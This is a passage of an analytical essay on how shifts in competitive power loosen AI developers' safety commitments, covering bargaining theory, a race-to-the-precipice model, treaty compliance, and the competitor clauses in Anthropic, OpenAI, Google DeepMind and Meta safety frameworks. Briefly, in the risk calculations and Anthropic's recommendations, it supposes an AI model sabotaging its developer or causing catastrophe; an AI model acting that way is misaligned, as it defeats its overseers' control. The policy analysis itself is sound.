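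Another commitment problem arises when the parties are bargaining over a source of power, such as high ground on a border. A state that gives it up becomes weaker and will then have to make further concessions. A developer that pauses training faces a similar problem if its rival uses the time to pull ahead. As Powell recounts, Fearon later showed that such bargaining can lead to war if one concession causes a sudden, large shift in the odds of winning, but need not if each concession shifts them only slightly, because the parties can then adjust step by step. A pause is therefore harder to agree on if a few more months of training might bring a breakthrough than if models improve gradually.

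Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection is even stronger for companies, because a developer that skips its tests leaves its rival's data centres intact, whereas a state at war can destroy its enemy's army. Skipping tests secures an advantage only if the head start lasts, for example because the customers the developer wins don't switch later. If rivals can catch up in a few months, the developer has much less reason to break the rule. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

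### How much safety a lead buys

Developers can be more or less careful, whereas the theories so far treat a rule as something a party either keeps or breaks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

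A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and how safely it behaves depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two values are equal, which gives

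$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead halves, the chance rises to 70%, although the team wants the same things as before and the technology is no more dangerous. Nothing else in these theories ties safety so directly to the balance of power.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. When μ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

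| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When the relative importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

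Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because no team can then tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. If μ and e are both low, knowing every team's capability can be safer.

No team in this model makes a promise, but the model suggests that if a rule required the leader to be safer than Δ/e, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader would then keep the rule only if something also restrained the runner-up.

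The 2013 model assumes a single race with one winner, where disaster can come only at the finish. AI developers actually release one system after another, and several can prosper at once. Later modellers dropped the fixed finishing line and found that a leader may be able to persuade a laggard to show restraint by sharing part of its technology. This can work in some cases where paying the laggard would not, but it depends on the gap between them, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large. As with the compensation Fearon describes, the stronger party gives up some of its advantage to make an agreement last. In the 2013 model a narrow lead means low safety, but this need not always be true if the companies have something to trade.

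### What a good record of compliance can hide

States comply with most of their treaties, although few carry serious penalties. Scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of capacity, or economic and social changes outside a state's control. They recommended technical and financial help, more transparency, and better procedures for settling disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call these scholars the managerial school and argue that their conclusion doesn't follow, because states choose which treaties to sign.

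Downs and colleagues compare the mistake of judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time may make no more mistakes than before, because they have switched to easier music. Similarly, states that cannot enforce demanding treaties may sign easy ones and comply with them. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

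In the prisoner's dilemma, deeper agreements need stronger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In one example, two states each charge tariffs of 100% and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. They can sustain a 5% cut by threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods after a breach. Threatening to end it permanently lets them sustain a cut of about 37%, which is the largest cut possible by this means.

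The history of trade agreements is consistent with the idea that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state accused of a violation could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless all the members reject it. Downs and colleagues infer that the deeper cuts would have been impossible without the stronger enforcement. The history doesn't quite establish that, because governments that want freer trade may favour both.

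The Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases that damage the ozone layer, shows how hard it is to judge an agreement's depth. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But Downs and colleagues cite research which found that it mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, so it may have contributed little to the excellent result. Measuring its contribution would require knowing what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues admit that their own measure of depth is crude for this reason, and that a few deep arms agreements seem to have lasted without enforcement provisions.

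All sixteen AI companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models could do. Such reporting helps sales, so it is weak evidence of whether they would keep a promise to delay a profitable model. Developers have kept some promises through several shifts in power, but if keeping them never required a sacrifice, those shifts did not test the developers' commitment.

If the argument is right, lawmakers who make safety duties more demanding also need to raise the penalties. In the repeated game, California's fine for violating a framework reduces T, the payoff from defecting. But the maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the fine may be enough to make a developer publish a document but is unlikely to make it withhold a model.

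### How a rule might outlast the balance behind it

Rules may constrain developers independently of the balance of power behind them, although a high compliance rate cannot prove that they do. Researchers on path dependence study how early choices become hard to reverse. Herrera (2026) draws on this work in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* to warn that AI's development may become locked in once institutions and organisations have built themselves around it. He is worried about harmful lock-in, but safety practices could become entrenched in the same way. A developer that has hired a testing team, redesigned its data centres for security and promised that security to business customers would have to undo much of that work to abandon its commitments, and it has already paid much of the cost of keeping them.

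A rule written into law can outlast the majority that passed it, because repeal takes time and votes. But where companies write their own safety frameworks, the law may preserve only the duty to have one.

Concern for its reputation can lead a developer to keep a promise precisely because the promise is expensive. Fearon notes that leaders sometimes fight costly wars to show that they are willing to fight, because other states cannot observe their resolve directly. Customers and governments can't directly observe how much a developer cares about safety either, so a developer may keep an expensive promise to prove that it does. But the developer gains nothing from this if nobody can tell whether it kept the promise, or if its customers can't switch to another developer.

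Entrenchment, law and reputation fit into the earlier formula because they change T, R or P. They make power matter less, but a large enough prize can still outweigh a fine or a damaged reputation. Habit and moral norms challenge the formula more fundamentally. If engineers regard releasing an untested model as out of the question, they don't weigh T against R, and a change in either makes no difference until someone overrules or replaces the engineers.

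In his review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman insists that the design of institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power. Maas discusses how small, informal groups of like-minded people can establish norms on which states later build institutions. Chesterman replies that this takes time that may not be available. He thinks that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and traces much of the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes within two years of the first summit, and the 2025 summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action". The institutes continued to exist, so their survival alone would be weak evidence that their original purpose had survived.

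If habit keeps rules in place, old commitments should last longer than new ones, and practices that employ many people should outlast written promises. If rules depend on the balance of power, the most burdensome promises should weaken first, regardless of age. AI developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023, which is little time for habits to form. Zhu found that most changes to the frameworks loosened them, which suggests that the commitments had not yet become entrenched, whatever the cause of the loosening.

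### Where the theories fit AI developers badly

In the repeated game, every company sees every breach. In practice, outsiders cannot watch a developer run its internal tests or guard its model weights. Suppose rivals notice a breach with probability q in each round. The condition for keeping the promise then becomes

$$d \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R) + q\,(R-P)}$$

With the starting payoffs, if rivals notice every breach, a company keeps the promise when d is at least 0.5. If they notice one breach in four, d must be at least 0.8, and if they notice one in ten, at least 0.91. Promises whose breaches are easy to notice, such as publishing a test report with every model, should therefore survive a shift in power better than promises about internal security.

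More disclosure, which the managerial school recommends, would make breaches easier to detect, because a published evaluation shows that a company did its tests. But the evaluation also reveals to rivals how capable the company's AI is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model that knowledge usually makes everyone less careful. An auditor who confirmed that the tests took place without revealing the scores could avoid part of this problem.

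The number of rounds is also uncertain. Developers release models often enough to have many chances to reward or punish one another over routine matters, but they may have to decide whether to hold back a very dangerous model only once or twice. If a company gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but sees a 40% chance that the present round will decide the race, its effective d is 0.57. It would keep the promise with the starting payoffs but not if the prize for leading had risen to 9. Fearon points out that repetition cannot sustain cooperation if the loser of one round may be eliminated, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Whether developers are in that position depends on whether a lead in AI could become permanent, which nobody knows yet.

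A catastrophe caused by one developer's AI model might harm every developer, including the one that caused it, whereas companies in an ordinary market don't usually share their competitors' disasters. If a company expects skipping safety tests to harm it more than being first would benefit it, it has no temptation to skip them, even without an agreement with its rivals. But companies disagree about the size of the danger, and the least worried company has the strongest temptation. A company may also think that its rivals are more reckless and that the world would be safer if it won. That belief has the same effect as enmity in the race model, where teams take risks even though a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

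Shared danger also weakens the threat that keeps both companies testing in the repeated game. Suppose the starting payoffs apply, with S = 0, and the danger becomes serious only if both companies skip their tests, costing each an expected 2. P then falls from 1 to −1. A company whose rival has broken the promise now gets 0 if it continues to test and −1 if it stops. Its threat to stop is no longer believable, so the rival can break the promise without expecting retaliation. One company then keeps testing while the other does not. If the company that tests is well ahead, most of the protection may remain, but if the other takes the lead, the promise can survive in full while its effect on risk largely disappears.

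Finally, many AI commitments are unilateral. When Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, no rival had made a matching promise, so none could punish a breach by withdrawing one. Some developers later added clauses that make their commitments depend on what competitors do. A unilateral commitment needs some other support, such as customers who would leave, staff who would resign or a government that would step in. These groups hold different kinds of power from a rival developer's. Chesterman observes that states control markets, infrastructure and important inputs, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with which safeguards. A company can therefore keep its rank among developers and still lose its reason to keep a promise if a government becomes its largest customer or its investors become less patient.

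## Clauses that loosen a company's commitments when rivals move ahead

A company that makes a unilateral commitment can state in advance what it will do if its rivals show less restraint. Anthropic has had some provision of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under these competitor clauses, a shift in the balance of power can change what a company has to do without anyone rewriting the commitment. Most of the clauses let a company do less when a rival is careless, but in its 2026 policy Anthropic also promises to do more when it is well ahead or when all its serious rivals are careful.

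The argument for doing less usually rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by other developers' models. If a rival has already released an unguarded model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little danger.

### Anthropic's exception before 2026

The first RSP combined a broad promise to pause with a very narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, quotes the footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was a case in which a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help stop it, so a rival that was merely ahead or careless would not have qualified.

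In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its own safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

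Version 2.0 kept only a narrower promise to pause training, but Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the new version maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The main text contained a promise to stop, but a footnote made that promise depend on other companies. Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

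### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, drops the implied promise to pause whenever the company cannot keep risk acceptably low. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, and that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

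The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, and expects to meet the industry standard. The plan and the recommendation differ more for models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, a level defined by the think tank RAND that would protect model weights against theft by states. Its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses.

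For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, run alignment tests and publish reports, but it does not promise to hold the model back if that argument fails. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out this plan.

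The level of security Anthropic recommends also depends on what rivals do. It wants developers to defend against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, so a wider agreement would lower each member's security costs.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the risk from the industry's AI systems high and cites marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally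 approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy covers three situations, and Anthropic promises to delay its work in two of them. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

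If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Waiting shrinks that lead, so if Anthropic is nine months ahead and its rivals keep working, the promise can delay it by at most about nine months, even if a convincing safety argument would take two years. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model is in a similar position, because the size of its lead limits how many precautions it can take and still win.

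When Anthropic has no lead, its duty to wait depends on its rivals' conduct. The duty applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, so one careless competitor is enough to remove it. If the condition is met, Anthropic will match or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its work until it can. The wording does not specify whether Anthropic must match the safest of these rivals or only the least safe.

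The remaining promise also covers less capable models, and a single competitor can trigger it. If a competitor has a safeguard that reduces the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's own, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to reduce them as much, but only if it could adopt the safeguard at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's. The company does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

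In all three situations, Anthropic has to act only if it has strong evidence. It admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether a situation applies, so it tends to have fewer duties when its rivals are secretive. Its duty under the lead promise begins only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but ends as soon as it stops believing that it is. Williams and Freund describe the change as a move from a high level of safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did less, to a lower level, which it raises if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A does not require any delay in a close race with one careless competitor.

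### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, words the three situations the same way. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic could also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it had always been free to do this and was only saying so more clearly. Because the addition describes a freedom, the company cannot breach it by choosing not to pause.

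The definition of "highly capable" has changed more, and it determines when both promises to delay apply. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that the doubling referred to the progress of AI as a whole and not to researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
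- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, research automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

If more compute and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year, progress at double speed would fit two years of growth into one and multiply it by 81.

Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Suppose automated research sped up progress while a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount. Unless Anthropic's models could also replace its researchers, they would not count as highly capable, and neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady.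 That may well be a better definition, but the decision also shows that Anthropic can change when Appendix A applies without changing its text.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 clause keeps the stricter safeguards as the default. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

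A rumour about a rival's unfinished model would not be enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception also covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. The clause can only loosen OpenAI's commitments, so it does not oblige the company to do more when the company has a lead or a rival is more careful.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind took a position closer to the one Anthropic adopted a year later. It said that some safeguards do much less good for society unless the whole field adopts them, and it presented these safeguards as recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind might decide whether to follow the framework itself based on what other organisations did. It set no standard of evidence for using this exception and did not promise to announce when it was doing so.

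Meta's framework of February 2025 included a comparison with other models in its highest danger threshold. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Once another available model enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would no longer meet the threshold, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception.

Each company judges its own clause, so the standard of evidence and the promised disclosures matter a great deal.

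| Clause | What the company must establish | If it cannot | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0: lower safeguards | A rival has crossed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Safeguards stay | An acknowledgement of the overall risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.0: wait while ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | No duty to wait | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
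| Anthropic, version 3.0: match careful rivals | Strong evidence about every highly capable competitor | No duty to match them or wait | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025: lower safeguards | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards stay | An announcement, and information comparing the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: depart from the framework | No stated standard | The company can decide either way | No promised notice |
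| Meta, February 2025: highest threshold | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | The threshold does not apply | Whatever Meta publishes about the model |

Outsiders could test part of OpenAI's claim by trying to get around the safeguards on two publicly available models, but they could not compare how well the two companies protect their model weights or how they handle models that only their own staff use.

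Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers can see nearly everything in the report and publish their criticisms, but they have no right to inspect competitors, so they can judge Anthropic's reasoning about its rivals but not whether its information about them is correct. Appendix A also doesn't require Anthropic to say when one of the appendix's situations applies, or why none does.

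### How the weakest developer can set the floor

Suppose three firms have equally capable models and protect them at different levels: firm A at 10, firm B at 8 and firm C at 3. If A and B may lower their safeguards to the level of the least protected capable rival, both can go down to 3. A requirement like OpenAI's, to stay more protective than that rival, would stop them at 4. In both cases, C's level determines how far A and B may lower their safeguards, but does not force them to do so.

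Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how a disaster would happen. Suppose a firm with safeguards at level s has an (11 − s)% chance of causing a disaster each year, which is 1% for A, 3% for B and 8% for C. A malicious user who can choose freely among the models will pick C's. If that is where the danger comes from, the risk is 8% both before and after A and B loosen their safeguards, so their marginal-risk argument is correct.

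Theft of model weights, or sabotage by the AI itself, could happen at each firm separately. If these chances are independent, the total risk at the start is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.92 \approx 11.7\%$$

and after A and B have gone down to level 4 it is

$$1 - 0.93 \times 0.93 \times 0.92 \approx 20.4\%$$

Here C's carelessness gives the other two no excuse, because their own safeguards were preventing disasters that C had nothing to do with.

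Each firm that loosens its safeguards also makes it easier for the next one to argue that its own contribution is small. B raises the total risk by nearly a third (from 11.7% to 15.3%) if it moves first, but by a fifth (from 17.0% to 20.4%) if A has already moved.

The conditions in the clauses limit this decline. Firm C counts only if it has a dangerous model or, under Anthropic's 2024 wording, is about to have one. Under OpenAI's clause, C's weak safeguards against biological misuse would not justify weaker ones against hacking. OpenAI's condition on overall risk would also rule out the increase from 11.7% to 20.4%, provided that the company accounts honestly for its own theft and sabotage risks.

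Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks sets a floor that doesn't depend on C. If those protections correspond to level 6, Anthropic cannot go below 6 while it keeps the promise. But it can revise what the protections include. In May 2025, the month it first applied them, Anthropic stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders, explaining that few employees could steal a model and that such theft hardly affected the risks in question.

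The same three firms show how the upward clauses work. Suppose Anthropic is firm B, at level 8, and all three models are highly capable. Because C cannot make a strong case for safety, Anthropic does not have to wait until it matches A's 10. It only has to make an effort to copy those of A's safeguards that it could adopt at similar cost. If C's model were too weak to count, and Anthropic had strong evidence about A, Anthropic would have to delay its work until it reached 10. If neither rival were close to having a highly capable model, Anthropic would have to argue that it had contained the risk, whatever the others' safeguards. So a highly capable C can release Anthropic from the duty to delay by being either careless or secretive, since Anthropic needs strong evidence about every highly capable competitor before that duty applies.

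As in the repeated game, the matching promise gives rivals a reason to cooperate only if they can see what the others are doing. It also lapses as soon as a careless newcomer develops a highly capable model. Anthropic says it will invest in demonstrating its safety in ways others can check. If every serious rival did the same, the promise could raise safety standards at all of them.

### The case for giving up the pause

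Anthropic (2026) said, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, that the previous version had partly worked. It had pushed the company to develop filters against biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it said this had mostly not happened.

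One reason was that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. With such unclear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking anyone else to slow down. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

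The strictest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable cyber institutions, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

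Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Williams and Freund report that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive measures or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This objection applies to any rule that a company both writes and judges, and it supports letting someone else make the judgement as much as it supports removing the penalty. It also applies to Appendix A, because Anthropic would have to delay its work if it declared its model highly capable and itself clearly ahead.

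### The people who relied on the promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with admitting early that it would not keep the promise. He still thinks the company broke commitments people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers to trust one another and for governments to trust developers. He says Anthropic now offers statements of intent and should stop calling them commitments.

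Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic could loosen its safeguards once someone else had crossed a threshold or was about to. One of Mowshowitz's objections is that, under the current text, Anthropic is willing to cross thresholds first, even if doing so would add a good deal of risk. This objection is too strong when Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, because it would then have to wait for a convincing safety argument. The objection is fair when Anthropic's lead is short or uncertain, or when a dangerous model falls below the "highly capable" threshold.

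The larger dispute is over what Anthropic had led people to believe. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a critic of the first RSP that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Under Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter makes the same complaint but exempts Karnofsky because he thinks Karnofsky's position has been consistent. Another commenter disagrees, pointing out that Karnofsky himself wrote the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

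Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that a commitment is only useful if others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He says Anthropic and its staff used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, the promise affected risk, perhaps for the worse, before Anthropic ever had to keep it.

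Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts some of this criticism in replies that Mowshowitz reproduces. He says that the company and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as far firmer than they were and showed poor judgement in doing so. He agrees that the RSP played some part in recruitment. But he disputes the point about regulation, saying the aim was to show that if-then rules worked so that governments could adopt them. He thinks it was better to learn from a voluntary policy than from a law that precise thresholds worked badly.

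Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. These views are compatible, because if companies can drop promises without consequence whenever circumstances change, nobody will believe their next ones, even if they were right to drop the old ones.

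Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that if all its competitors were "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort, although he expects Anthropic to choose to do better. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the published risk reports, but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

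### Whether the exchange was worth it

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They see three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures, as it did. They prefer this last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

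They value the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and the Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead and also cover some models that only its staff use. They stress that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a finding of unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will also cause much less alarm than one that pauses work. They fear that other developers will loosen their own commitments without publishing similar reports, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

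Anthropic still has an incentive to understate marginal risk, because it can use it to justify going ahead, but it now has to put the argument in writing and get more people to approve it. Williams and Freund do not consider an alternative based on OpenAI's clause. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and allowed exceptions only if it had confirmed evidence about a rival, announced the exception publicly, and committed to remaining safer than that rival. This would not have solved the problem of safeguards that no company can build alone, but it would have put the burden of proof on going ahead.

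If the problem is that any company acting alone would fall too far behind, Anthropic's own reasoning should make it a leading advocate of regulation that binds every company. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short, though they acknowledge that the political climate is difficult. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

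Anthropic cites competition as a reason for the change, but the timing does not tie the change to any particular shift in the company's position. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before it took effect. Events in early 2026 that affected Anthropic's market position or its relations with the government therefore cannot have started the revision. They could still have influenced the final wording or the board's decision, since Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only shortly before Anthropic published them.

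## Market position, investors and staff

A rival's progress can weaken a company's safety commitments only by influencing decisions made by people inside that company, such as when to release a model, how long to test it and what to promise next. The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 describe many of the commercial pressures on those decisions. Yet that year OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training runs and releases, sometimes when the timing was bad for their business.

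### From a rival's release to a safety decision

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft prospectus in which the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". A developer that skips a release can therefore expect to lose income, and its customers may not wait for the next one. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

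Anthropic can lose customers more easily than it can get out of its spending commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the registration document, cites a Wall Street Journal count of about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these agreements, so slowing down does little to reduce what it owes.

Anthropic's position slipped quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers weak by the company's own standards. He blames several Opus models that users disliked, data-retention issues with Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

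Testing is especially exposed to this kind of pressure because it comes late in development. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the company can shorten little else. It can cut testing time without breaking its safety framework, provided the framework doesn't specify how long tests must last. It can also launch first and publish the safety report later, or narrow the promise before the next model.

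Late and missing reports are the easiest of these to document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. The three releases came within four months in a crowded market, but that doesn't establish that competition caused the gaps. A late report suggests that the launch took priority over telling the public about the tests, but it doesn't prove that the tests were short.

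Safety work also competes for money and chips long before a launch. Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The company also wrote that it believes the market will reward trustworthy systems. If it is wrong, that 6% will become harder to justify as it loses customers.

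### How short the leads are

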